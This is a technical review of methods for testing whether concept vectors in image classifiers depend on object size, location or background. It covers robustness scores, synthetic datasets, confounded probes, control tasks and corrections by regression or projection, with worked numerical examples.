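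Yung and colleagues acknowledge that cutting and pasting objects could affect their results. They note that other researchers had successfully trained segmentation networks on pasted images. They also average over more than 1,000 combinations of object and background, and compare networks with one another instead of relying on absolute numbers. These precautions are less helpful for a concept vector, because averaging does not remove an artefact that all the images share, such as a hard outline, and a test of one vector in one network does not compare networks.

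Generative editing can make a pasted object's outline less noticeable. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited 4,352 photographs of animals with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in small steps. They removed the animal, filled the hole, and resized the animal to cover 10%, 8% or 5% of the image, or as much as would fit. They then added noise to the background and removed the noise over 25 steps, inserting an equally noisy copy of the animal at each step so that the two blended. The Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when a set of images more closely resembles real photographs, was 32.59 for the blended images and 50.64 for simple pasting.

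The blending can alter the background, and the filled hole may contain artefacts. As a control, Li and colleagues added noise to the images and removed it without resizing anything. A ResNet50's accuracy fell by 1.97 percentage points, compared with 21.26 points when the animal covered 5% of the image. The noise step therefore explains little of the loss, but the control did not test the effect of the filling because there was no hole to fill.

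Two further checks would help test whether the filled background affects the result. The first runs the probe on the emptied background, where it should find no leg. The second compares two edited versions, such as 10% and 5%, instead of an edited image with the original, so that both contain filled background. Li and colleagues also found that their diffusion model had difficulty producing good images of people, which is a drawback for testing pedestrian detectors.

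### The augmentation robustness score

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues have published a paired test of concept vectors, though not for size. They apply a transformation that should leave the concept in place, such as a horizontal flip, and scale v to length 1. The shift |v · Δz| can then be no larger than ‖Δz‖, the length of the whole change in the activations, which gives a score between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − mean(|v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖)

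The fraction is the absolute cosine between the concept vector v and the change. R is 1 if every change is perpendicular to v and 0 if every change lies along it. The researchers preferred R to counting changed decisions because a probe's predicted probability could fall from nearly 1 to just above 0.5 without changing the probe's decision.

They tested 148 concepts in a late layer of ResNet50 with four transformations: flipping the image, adding noise, removing the colour and replacing the background with a random one. The table gives the average scores for three kinds of vector. The Mixed-CAVs and Joint-CAVs scored between the Pattern-CAVs and the Segmentation-CAVs.

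| Vector | Flip | Noise | Greyscale | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.938 |
| Pattern-CAV | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation-CAV | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Classifier, one weight per channel | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Pattern-CAV, one weight per channel | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation-CAV, one weight per channel | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

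Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe these values as high. They also report that methods tend to be less robust when their vectors for different concepts resemble one another. The position-specific Segmentation-CAVs are an exception. Of the five position-specific methods, they had the highest average cosine similarity across concepts (0.336) but were also the most robust.

### What a random direction would score

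A score of 0.94 or 0.98 looks close to perfect, but in a layer this large almost any vector would score close to 1. The following baseline is not in the paper. The layer has 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, or d = 100,352 activations. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is approximately normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so its average absolute value is √(2/(πd)). The expected score of a random direction is therefore

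R_random ≈ 1 − √(2/(πd)) = 1 − 0.0025 = 0.9975

All the position-specific vectors in the table score below this. The classifier's average absolute cosine is 0.011 for flips and 0.062 for new backgrounds, about 4 and 25 times the value for a random direction. The vectors are unusually sensitive to the transformations by comparison with a random direction.

Vectors with one weight per channel have a different baseline because they have only 2,048 free weights. A random vector of this kind has an expected score between 0.982 and 1, depending on how evenly the change is spread over the grid. A flip hardly changes any channel's total, so nearly any such vector scores close to 1. The classifier's score of 0.995 for flips is therefore largely due to the shared weights.

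Random directions may also be the wrong comparison. A Pattern-CAV is a weighted sum of the activations of its training images, and real activations occupy only a small part of the space. If the vectors and the changes both varied evenly within the same 100 dimensions, the expected score would be 1 − √(2/(100π)), or 0.92, and the classifier's 0.938 for backgrounds would be slightly better than chance. A researcher could test this by fitting vectors to two sets of random images and computing R for them on the same pairs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do not report this test. They warn that most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but they apply this to the similarity between concepts, not to R.

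Their own accuracy figures show that a high R can be misleading. The classifier probes had a background score of 0.938, but they were right on only 55.1% of images with random backgrounds, compared with 82.9% of ordinary test images. That is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

### Scaling the shift by the concept's own gap

R compares the shift with the total change in the activations, most of which may have nothing to do with the concept. A more useful comparison is with the difference the concept itself makes to the readout. No published test appears to use the following measure for size:

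size effect = mean(v · Δz) / (m₊ − m₋)

Here x shows the large version of the object and T(x) the small one. m₊ and m₋ are the average readouts for images with and without the concept, with equal numbers of large and small objects. An effect of 0.5 means that enlarging the object raises the readout half as much as adding the concept does. The effect keeps the sign of each shift, so shifts of +1 and −1 on two images average to 0, whereas R counts them as if both were in the same direction.

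The researcher should also apply the formula to objects without the concept, such as lamp posts of the same two sizes on the same backgrounds. The table shows the results for legs and for other objects in cases A and B of the two-unit example. A large leg gives (2, 3) in case A and (3, 3) in case B. In both cases, a small leg gives (2, 1) and other objects give (0, 1) and (0, 3).

| Case and vector | R for legs | Gap, m₊ − m₋ | Size effect for legs | Size effect for other objects |
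|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, (2, 1) | 0.55 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, (1, 0) | 0.55 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, (2, −1) | 1 | 5 | 0 | −0.4 |

R is the same for (2, 1) in case A and (1, 0) in case B, but for different reasons. In case A, the readout rises by the same amount for legs and other objects as they grow, so the vector partly measures size itself. In case B, the readout rises with size only for legs, so size affects only the response to legs. The last row shows why other objects need testing too. The vector (2, −1) appears unaffected by size when tested only on legs, but its readout for other objects falls as they grow.

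R also depends on activations that don't affect the probe's readout. Suppose case B had a third unit that rises by 20 whenever an object grows and has a weight of 0 in the concept vector, which becomes (1, 0, 0). The change in activations would be (1, 2, 20), with a length of about 20.1, and R would rise from 0.55 to 0.95. The readouts for legs and the size effect of 0.4 would stay the same.

A large size effect does not necessarily cause errors, because a low enough threshold still accepts legs of both sizes in case B. The share of pairs in which the probe's decision changes is therefore worth reporting alongside the size effect. Measuring at several sizes is better than at two, because a readout that peaks at medium size could be the same for small and large objects, and two measurements would then miss the effect.

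### Location experiments with a synthetic dataset

Nicolson and colleagues came closest to running this test in full, but for location instead of size. They created Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn images in which the researcher controls every property. Each image is 256 pixels wide and contains four shapes, called elements. Each element has a colour, brightness, size (48 to 80 pixels), shape, texture, texture shift (which moves the pattern within the shape) and position.

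Each class combines properties, as in "striped triangles", so an accurate network must use those properties, and the researcher knows in advance which concepts should matter. A small convolutional network reached 99.98% validation accuracy on the standard version. For the location experiments, Nicolson and colleagues added classes that also depend on where an element is, such as "striped triangles on the left".

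They then fitted vectors on striped elements anywhere in the image, only on the left, and only on the right. For each concept, they trained 30 vectors with the same positive images and different random negatives. To see where a vector has its weight, they arranged it back into the layer's grid and computed a spatial norm at every position (i, j):

S_ij = √(Σ_k v_ijk²)

The sum runs over the channels k. For example, a position with weights 3 and −4 has a norm of 5. The researchers used the norm instead of the average weight because positive and negative weights can cancel in an average while still having a large effect on the directional derivative.

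Vectors fitted on images without a location restriction had uniform norms across the grid, averaged over 30 vectors. Vectors fitted on images with the concept on the left had high norms on the left and norms near zero elsewhere, and the pattern was reversed when the concept was on the right. Norms also followed the concept's location in ImageNet photographs, where the researchers restricted "striped" to the edges or the middle of the image by greying out the other region.

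Individual vectors for "striped", fitted with different negatives in a ResNet50, each had an uneven pattern of norms, and the unevenness disappeared only in the average. Averaging could hide a dependence on size in the same way. If half the vectors had a size effect of 0.3 and the other half −0.3, the average would be 0 even though every vector depended on size.

The readouts confirmed the location dependence. For the location-specific vectors, v · φ(x) had clearly separate distributions for images with stripes on the left and images with stripes on the right. The images were not matched pairs, but the dataset's colours, shapes and textures were random, so there is little besides location to explain the separation.

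Nicolson and colleagues computed TCAV scores to test whether the network's output depended on location. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the scores were high for "striped", "triangle" and the left-hand versions of both. The scores for the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from those of vectors fitted on random images. TCAV therefore detected a dependence that the researchers had built into the classes, which makes the test more credible for networks whose behaviour is unknown. Scores also varied with location in a vision transformer, though much less than in a ResNet50.

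In a skin-cancer network, the vectors for "dark borders", meaning black bands at the edges of a photograph, had most of their weight at the top of the image. Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the training images horizontally and vertically to remove any bias towards one side. The vectors became more accurate, but their spatial norms remained uneven, so the asymmetry seems to lie partly in the network's activations. Balancing the training images for size might likewise improve a vector without removing its size dependence.

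### The same protocol for object size

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for object size, so the following design is a proposal. Elements suits it because size is already one of the controllable properties. However, its sizes range only from 48 to 80 pixels, a factor of 1.7, whereas a pedestrian's height in the image changes by a factor of five between distances of 10 and 50 metres. The researcher would have to extend the range, for example to 16–80 pixels, and train new networks on it.

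1. Train one network on the standard classes, which do not depend on size, and another that also has classes such as "large striped triangles". The second network has to use size, so the test should detect it there.
2. Fit 30 vectors for "striped" on small elements, 30 on large elements and 30 on elements of all sizes. Fit another set on random images as a baseline.
3. Draw new test images in pairs that differ only in the size of the elements.
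4. Compute the size effect of every vector for striped and unstriped elements, and compare its distribution with the baseline.
5. Compute the TCAV scores of the small and large vectors for the classes that depend on size.

The choice of negative images in the second step affects what the result means. In case A, small legs give (2, 1), and other objects of both sizes average (0, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −1), and the same calculation for large legs gives (2, 1). These vectors have size effects of −0.5 and 0.5, even though the leg unit responds identically at both sizes. The effects arise because the negatives include both sizes, so being small helps distinguish the small legs from them. With negatives that match the legs in size, both vectors become (2, 0) and both effects are 0.

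In case C, where different units respond to small and large legs, size-matched negatives do not remove the size effect. The vector fitted on small legs gives a readout of 2 for a small leg and 0 for a large one, a size effect of −2. The vector fitted on large legs has a size effect of 2. Comparing the two kinds of negatives therefore shows whether the size dependence comes from the choice of training images or from how the network represents the concept.

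Spatial norms are less useful for size than for location because left and right correspond to different positions in the grid, while size has no axis of its own. If large elements can appear anywhere, the norms of a vector for "large and striped" may be as uniform as those for "striped", so the size effect has to be used instead to test for dependence on size.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to scale an element's texture with its size. If the stripes widen as the element grows, the network receives a different pattern, and if they keep their width, it receives more stripes. Running the test both ways would separate the network's response to the element's size from its response to the width of the stripes.

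The same steps would work for legs in photographs, using pasted or generated pairs instead of drawn ones. If two methods of making the pairs gave the same result, an editing artefact would be a less likely cause. The test pairs should also be made with a different method from any resized images used to fit the vector. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a robustness score loses its diagnostic value when training and testing use the same transformation.

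## When the probe learns size or background instead of the concept

A vector for "leg" can have a large size effect either because the network responds differently to small and large legs or because legs and size were correlated in the images used to fit the vector. In the second case the probe is confounded, meaning its vector partly encodes a feature that only accompanied the concept.

This can happen even in case A, where the leg unit has the same value for small and large legs. Suppose every training image with a leg shows a large one, (2, 3), and every image without a leg shows a small object of another kind, (0, 1). The difference between the averages is (2, 2), so size contributes half of the vector's squared length. For vectors computed as a difference between averages, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got the highest accuracy with a threshold halfway between the readouts of the two averages.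 In this example the readouts are 10 and 2, so the threshold is 6. The table compares (2, 2) with (2, 0), the vector that results when half the objects in each group are large.

| Object | Activations | Readout of (2, 2), threshold 6 | Readout of (2, 0), threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large leg | (2, 3) | 10 | 4 |
| Small leg | (2, 1) | 6 | 4 |
| Large other object | (0, 3) | 6 | 0 |
| Small other object | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

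With (2, 2), a small leg and a large lamp post both score exactly at the threshold, so the probe cannot distinguish them. Test images collected in the same way as the training images would not reveal the problem, because they contain no small legs or large lamp posts.

Real collections are rarely so extreme. If a share q of the legs and a share 1 − q of the other objects are large, the readout of a large leg is 4q above the threshold and that of a small leg is 4(1 − q) above it. For q = 0.9, these distances are 3.6 and 0.4, so a little noise can make the probe miss small legs. Even if it misclassifies half of the small legs and half of the large objects that aren't legs, its accuracy is 95% on a test set with the same proportions.

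A probe can pick up size even when the sizes are balanced. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied probes that maximise the margin, as a support vector machine does. They proved that such a probe will use an accompanying feature even if the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. The accompanying feature only has to predict the label for the hardest examples, those closest to the boundary. Their experiments used text, but the proof applies to any frozen layer that meets its assumptions.

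The numbers in this example are not from their paper. Each unit's value is its deviation from its average, and a positive value for the second unit means that the object is large.

| Object | Activations | Distance from the boundary, (1, 0) | Distance from the boundary, (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large leg, hard to see | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Small leg, easy to see | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Small object resembling a leg | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
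| Large object unlike a leg | (−3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |

Half the legs and half the other objects are large, so size and the label are uncorrelated. But the direction with the widest margin is still (1, 1), which weights size as heavily as legs. The difference between the two groups' averages is (4, 0), which ignores size. A researcher who uses a classifier therefore has to balance size among the difficult images as well as in the whole set.

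### Probes trained without any example of the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a probe can do using only the features that accompany a concept. They did this on the same ResNet50 layer for each of the 148 concepts in their robustness tests.

1. Train an ordinary classifier probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it.
2. Run the probe on further images that lack the concept, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
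3. Train a second probe with these 50 false positives as its "positive" examples and the original 50 negatives as its negatives.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out images, half of which contain the concept.

(The paper's pseudocode passes the whole pool of further images to the second probe, but the text describes training on the false positives, so this is probably a misprint.)

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes trained without any examples of the concept averaged 74%. Guessing gives 50%, so the ordinary probes scored 31 percentage points above chance and the others scored 24. The two vectors for a concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

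The accuracy is stronger evidence than the cosine, because both probes share their negatives. If the average of one set of negatives is subtracted from the averages of two random sets of positives, the noise in the negatives alone gives the two resulting vectors a cosine of about 0.5. Classifier vectors may not behave in exactly the same way, so a useful baseline would be a probe trained on 50 randomly chosen images without the concept against the same negatives. Shared negatives cannot explain the 74% accuracy, since random positives would leave it near 50%.

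Some of what the second probe learned may not be "spurious". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use the word for any feature that predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. The false positives for "car" suggest that the probe had learned roads and buildings, which are clearly background. But those for "dog" suggest that it had learned features of living animals, such as fur, which is part of what a dog looks like.

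The ordinary vectors seem to contain the concept mixed with its usual surroundings. A step along the "dog" vector raised the output for ImageNet's 117 dog-breed classes about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes. This held for every fitting method.

### Locating the evidence in the image

Because a linear probe's score is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each position in the grid contributes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues spread the intercept b evenly over the P positions:

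a_p(x) = b/P + Σ_k v_{k,p} φ_{k,p}(x)

These contributions add up to the probe's score. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the concept's mask, averaged over images:

segmentation score = mean( Σ_{p in mask} max(a_p, 0) / Σ_p max(a_p, 0) )

If two cells on a car contribute 3 and 1, two cells on the road contribute 4 and 2, and a cell of sky contributes −5, the score is 4/10, or 0.4.

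The classifier vectors scored 0.161, so on average about five sixths of their positive evidence came from outside the object. This score should be compared with a baseline, because a map with equal values everywhere scores the share of the grid that the object covers, which is 0.08 for an object on 4 of 49 cells and 0.33 for one on 16. A comparison between small and large objects should therefore divide the score by the share covered. Even then, the location of the evidence is only a rough guide to what it represents, because in a late layer the receptive field of a cell on the road can include the car.

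The contribution maps also showed, unlike other visualisations, that many vectors for "building" relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Vectors with one weight per channel were much less prone to this.

Another way to test whether a probe depends on a concept is to cover that concept in the image. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes such a test on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use them to produce an output. When researchers masked the part of the image containing a concept, the models still output certain values for it. To test a probe for legs, a researcher could cover the legs and leave the rest of the person visible. If the readout stays high, the probe is relying on something other than the legs.

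### Random backgrounds and pasting artefacts

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' classifier probes did little better than guessing on test images with random backgrounds that did not contain the concept. The table shows how the other vectors compare.

| Vector | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Pattern-CAV | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
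| Mixed-CAV | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 |
| Segmentation-CAV | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Classifier, one weight per channel | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Pattern-CAV, one weight per channel | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 |
| Mixed-CAV, one weight per channel | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |
| Segmentation-CAV, one weight per channel | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |

No vector does well on random backgrounds. Segmentation-CAVs do best there but worst on the original images, and they require masks and tend to learn textures. A Mixed-CAV with one weight per channel matches the classifier on the original images and does slightly better on random backgrounds. The choice of vector also depends on how many training images are available. Pattern-CAVs were accurate with few images but did not improve with more, while classifiers and Segmentation-CAVs did improve.

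Pasting could itself cause some of the loss by introducing hard outlines, mismatched lighting or distracting objects in the new background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report no control that separates these effects from the effect of removing the usual background.

Their results suggest that artefacts are not the whole explanation. If pasting mainly damaged the activations on the object itself, the Segmentation-CAVs should have degraded as much as the classifiers. Instead, the classifier lost about 85% of its accuracy above chance, and the Segmentation-CAV lost about a third. With one weight per channel, the losses were closer, at 80% and 53%, so artefacts could explain more of the classifier's loss in that case.

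A control would paste each car onto a different street scene with its own cars removed. These images have the same pasted outlines and mismatched lighting as the images with random backgrounds, but they keep the usual kind of background. If accuracy were 83% on the originals, 75% on other streets and 55% on random backgrounds, about 8 points of the loss would come from pasting and 20 from the change of scene. The test images without cars should also contain pasted objects, or the outline could become a cue.

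### Entangled concepts and a misleading TCAV score

Researchers can rarely tell from photographs what a network uses, so Nicolson and colleagues studied confounded concept vectors with Elements, their dataset of computer-drawn shapes. They call one concept's vector entangled with a second concept if every image with the second concept gives a higher readout than every image without it. For example, a "red" vector is entangled with "triangle" if it also separates images with triangles from images without them.

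They trained networks on three versions of the dataset:

| Version | Relation between "red" and "triangle" | Cosine between their vectors |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely | No positive association |
| E2 | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have other colours | Small and positive |
| E3 | Everything red is a triangle, and every triangle is red | Close to that between two vectors for the same concept |

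For the class "striped triangles" in E1, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers. In E2, "red" also had a high score, although colour is not part of the class definition.

This can happen because the probe's positive images can share more than the concept. Each positive image for "red" contains four red elements, which in E2 are all triangles, while the negatives are random images. Suppose one unit of the layer responds to red and another to triangles, and that 30% of the elements in the negatives are red and 40% are triangles. The "red" vector is the average activation for the positives minus the average for the negatives, or (1, 1) − (0.3, 0.4) = (0.7, 0.6). If the class output depends only on the triangle unit, its gradient is (0, 1), and the derivative along the "red" vector is 0.6 for every image. The TCAV score for "red" is then 1, even though the class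 output does not depend on colour.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably ignored color, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. But red is evidence for a triangle in E2, so a network could count red slightly in favor of a triangle and still classify every image correctly. Changing a striped triangle from red to blue and comparing the outputs would test this directly.

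The same problem could arise with size. If all the "leg" examples are large and the network's output rises with object size, the TCAV score for "leg" can be high whether or not the network uses legs.

### The choice of negative images in a melanoma network

Nicolson and colleagues also found that the negative images can change what a vector means in their network, which recognises melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. Dermatologists look for signs such as regular or irregular vascular structures, and a second dataset had expert labels for 12 such clinical concepts. The researchers fitted vectors using 70 images per concept.

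With random lesion photographs as negatives, the probes for these clinical concepts reached only 50–65% accuracy. Using photographs without the concept as negatives raised accuracy to 60–75%, but vectors for opposite concepts then tended to resemble each other most. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular ones, and zero or negative similarity with the vectors for all other concepts. This pattern did not appear with random negatives.

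This probably happened because the two concepts shared the same negative examples. A probe trained to distinguish regular vascular structures from none at all can succeed by detecting any vascular structure, and so can the probe for irregular ones. The shared negatives also add the same noise to both probes, as they do for the false-positive probes.

Nicolson and colleagues judged that neither set of vectors for the clinical concepts supported meaningful TCAV scores. This was hard to tell from the scores themselves, because many were consistent across layers, and those for irregular signs were high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect.

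### Matching sizes and adding hard negatives

The simplest remedy is to choose images in which object size does not predict whether the concept is present. For every image with a leg, the researcher finds one without a leg whose main object is equally large. Random photographs often have no obvious main object, so the researcher has to choose these negative examples deliberately. A good match for a person with visible legs is a person of the same height whose legs are hidden behind a parked car.

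If exact matches are scarce, the researcher can sort the images into size bands, compute the difference between the averages within each band, and average the results:

v = mean over bands of (μ₊,band − μ₋,band)

In case A, both size bands give (2, 0), even if most legs are large and most other objects are small. In case B, the small band gives (2, 0) and the large band gives (3, 0), so the response to legs itself grows with size.

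Giving a rare group the same total weight as a common one makes the estimate less precise. With 45 images of large legs and 5 of small ones, this weighting makes the 50 images about as informative as 18 equally weighted ones. Matching also controls only for the property the researcher measured. If the groups are matched on size, small legs may still appear mostly on streets and large ones mostly indoors.

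Hard negatives are images without the concept that a probe tends to accept. In the extreme version of case A, adding a single large object without a leg, (0, 3), to the negatives changes a support vector machine's direction from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The difference between averages changes only from (2, 2) to (2, 1.96) if 1 of 50 negatives is large. Too many hard negatives can overcorrect. If half the legs and all the negatives are large, the difference is (2, −1), and the readout for a leg falls as the leg gets larger. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest searching for hard negatives but leave this to future work.

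### Control tasks with shuffled labels

Researchers who probe language models often check their results with random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

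| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can also memorise nearly any tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language, because it forces a word such as "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the selectivity measure would have ranked one probe as the least selective, but a different test indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that, because the control task's labels are random, activations cannot encode it.

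A vision probe that relies on size can still have high selectivity. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to use them for properties of whole sentences. Photographs are like sentences because each one usually occurs only once. A probe cannot have memorised a random label for a photograph it has never received, so its control accuracy on new photographs is about 50%, however much it relies on size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That inference fails when an accompanying feature, such as size, predicts the labels. For example, the probe (2, 2) would have perfect accuracy on large legs and small lamp posts, and therefore high selectivity.

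A more useful control keeps the relation between size and the label but destroys any other link between the representation and the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position instead of size. Its probes predict whether an internal state from one point in a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers transplant it. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by using position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the real labels only among states from the same position.

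All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control on AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The average advantage was 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

To test a probe for legs, a researcher would shuffle the labels within each size band. Suppose 90% of the legs and 10% of the other objects are large. A probe that uses only size is right 90% of the time on both the real and the shuffled labels. If the probe trained on the real labels reaches 95%, it beats this control by only 5 points, compared with 45 points when the labels are shuffled across the whole set.

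A probe with many weights may overfit the shuffled labels and score below 90%, which would make the real probe look better than it is. A classifier fitted to the size measurement alone is therefore a useful second baseline. If the real probe beats both baselines, it uses something besides size, but its vector may still encode size.

### Regressing size out or projecting it out

A researcher can also correct for size statistically. One method is to predict every activation from size, subtract the prediction, and fit the probe to what remains. If size and legs are correlated, this also subtracts part of the response to legs. In case A, suppose three quarters of the legs and one quarter of the other objects are large. The leg unit then averages 1.5 for large objects and 0.5 for small ones. After the subtraction, its value is 0.5 for a large leg and 1.5 for a small one, although the network responded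 equally to both.

It is better to estimate both effects together, by adding relative size r to the regression behind the Pattern-CAV and minimising the sum over all images of

‖φ(x) − t v − r u − b‖²

Here t is again the concept label, and u is the change in the activations per unit of size. In case A, the solution for v is proportional to (1, 0) however common each of the four kinds of object is, as long as all four occur. The regression assumes that activations change linearly with size and in the same way for every object, so case B needs an extra t × r term.

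The estimate becomes less reliable as size and the concept become more closely correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of v grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

compared with uncorrelated data. When 95% of the legs and 5% of the other objects are large, ρ is 0.9 and the variance is about five times as high.

Projection starts from a vector that already exists and removes an unwanted direction u, scaled to length 1:

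v′ = v − (v · u) u

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the false-positive vector from the ordinary vector in this way. After the removal, synthetic images generated to match the "car" vector contained much less vegetation and road.

The result depends on how well u isolates size. If the false positives in case A are large objects that leave the leg unit at 0, the false-positive vector is (0, 3) − (0, 1) = (0, 2), and removing its direction from (2, 2) leaves (2, 0). But if the false positives are lamp posts that resemble legs and give (1, 3), the false-positive vector is (1, 2), and removing its direction leaves (0.8, −0.4). This vector gives 1.2 for a small leg and 0.4 for a large one, so the correction has reversed the size effect.

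Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that this danger is general. A probe trained to find the unwanted feature is also likely to use the wanted one, so projecting out the probe's direction mixes or damages both features. Some methods repeat the projection until no probe can find the unwanted feature, which can eventually destroy all the information in the layer. In the paper's experiments on text, the damage was greater when the two features were more strongly correlated.

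Estimating u from paired images avoids this problem because the pairs differ only in size. In case A, the average change is (0, 2), and removing that direction leaves the correct vector. In case B, legs change by (1, 2) and other objects by (0, 2). No single direction describes both changes, and removing both directions would leave nothing.

Without pairs, the researcher must at least choose how to fit u. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) fits vectors to the confounder itself and cites evidence from Pahde and colleagues favouring Pattern-CAVs.

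*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead adds a training penalty that pushes the vectors for different concepts towards right angles. The vectors remained meaningful, and moving activations along them could add or remove one concept without affecting correlated ones. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues doubt that such a penalty achieves much on its own, because a large layer has so many nearly perpendicular directions. They expect it to require training many vectors together.

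### When size and the concept never vary separately

All of these remedies need at least a few small legs or large objects without legs. If every leg is large and every other object is small, no size band contains both, so there is nothing to compare within a band and shuffling within bands changes nothing. The regression also has no unique solution, because ρ = 1. In case A, any vector (a, b) with a + b > 0 separates the training images perfectly, so the data don't determine whether the vector for "leg" is (1, 0), (0, 1) or something between them.

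New images can resolve this if the network itself learned from varied data. The researcher can render or paste small legs and large lamp posts. Even a few such images would rule out (0, 1).

They may not help if size and the concept were also correlated in the network's training data. In E3, training never required the network to represent red and triangles separately, so there may be no "red" vector to find. Showing it a blue triangle would reveal how it responds to an unfamiliar combination, but not that it had learned two concepts.

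Image resolution also limits the sizes at which some concepts are visible. Eyelashes cannot be seen on a face ten pixels high, so a test of whether their representation depends on size can only use faces large enough to show them.

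## How recognition changes with object size in current models

Image classifiers generally recognise small objects less well than large ones, even though Schwalbe concluded that AlexNet and VGG16 represent body parts in much the same way at different sizes. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, pasted objects of different sizes into images 224 pixels wide. When they shrank the objects from 112 to 56 pixels, or from half to a quarter of the image's height, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 72.4% to 45.8%. Schwalbe would have classed these two sizes as "middle" and "far".

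Both results can be true, since they come from different networks, and one concerns whole objects while the other concerns body parts. Even a network whose concept vectors don't change at all with object size could miss small objects, because size can affect its output in other ways.

### Three ways to miss a small object

A network may miss small objects because each one covers too few pixels or tokens (a token is a list of numbers representing one image patch). It may also represent small objects differently from large ones, or its output may favour objects that cover more area.

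The table shows a made-up network for each cause. Each network has two units at every grid position, and both are zero where there is no leg. A large leg covers 16 positions and a small leg covers 4. The output is the sum of the first unit's values over the grid, and the network detects a leg if the sum exceeds 10. The last two columns give the results of applying a concept vector to small legs at each position.

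| Cause | Cell of a large leg | Cell of a small leg | Output, large and small | Vector fitted on large legs | Vector fitted on small legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few pixels or tokens | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 16 and 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Different representation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 16 and 0 | Fails | Works |
| Output favours area | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 16 and 4 | Works | Works |

All three networks detect every large leg and miss every small one, so the three have the same accuracy at each size, and only the probes can distinguish them. The probe must read each position separately, because a probe that sums or averages over the grid is itself biased towards large areas.

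Real networks can have all three problems at once, and the probes' results will be graded. If a vector fails in a late layer but works in an earlier one, the image contained enough detail and the network lost it between those layers, for example when it reduced the grid to fewer positions.

The remedy for poor recognition of small objects depends on the cause. Higher resolution helps if too few tokens cover the object, and more training images of small objects may help if the network represents small and large objects differently. If the output favours objects that cover more area, changing how the network combines evidence from different positions may be enough.

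### Size bias in ImageNet

Most classifiers learn from photographs in which the object is large. Fatima and colleagues measured this for every class in ImageNet, using the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. A class's size score is the average relative size of its objects, and its centre score is

mean( 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|) )

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the centre of the box and the centre of the image, in relative coordinates. A box centred 0.3 to the right of the image's centre and 0.1 above it scores 0.7. The average size score in ImageNet is about 0.5, so a typical object's box fills half the picture. "Toyshop" has the highest size score and "balance beam" the lowest.

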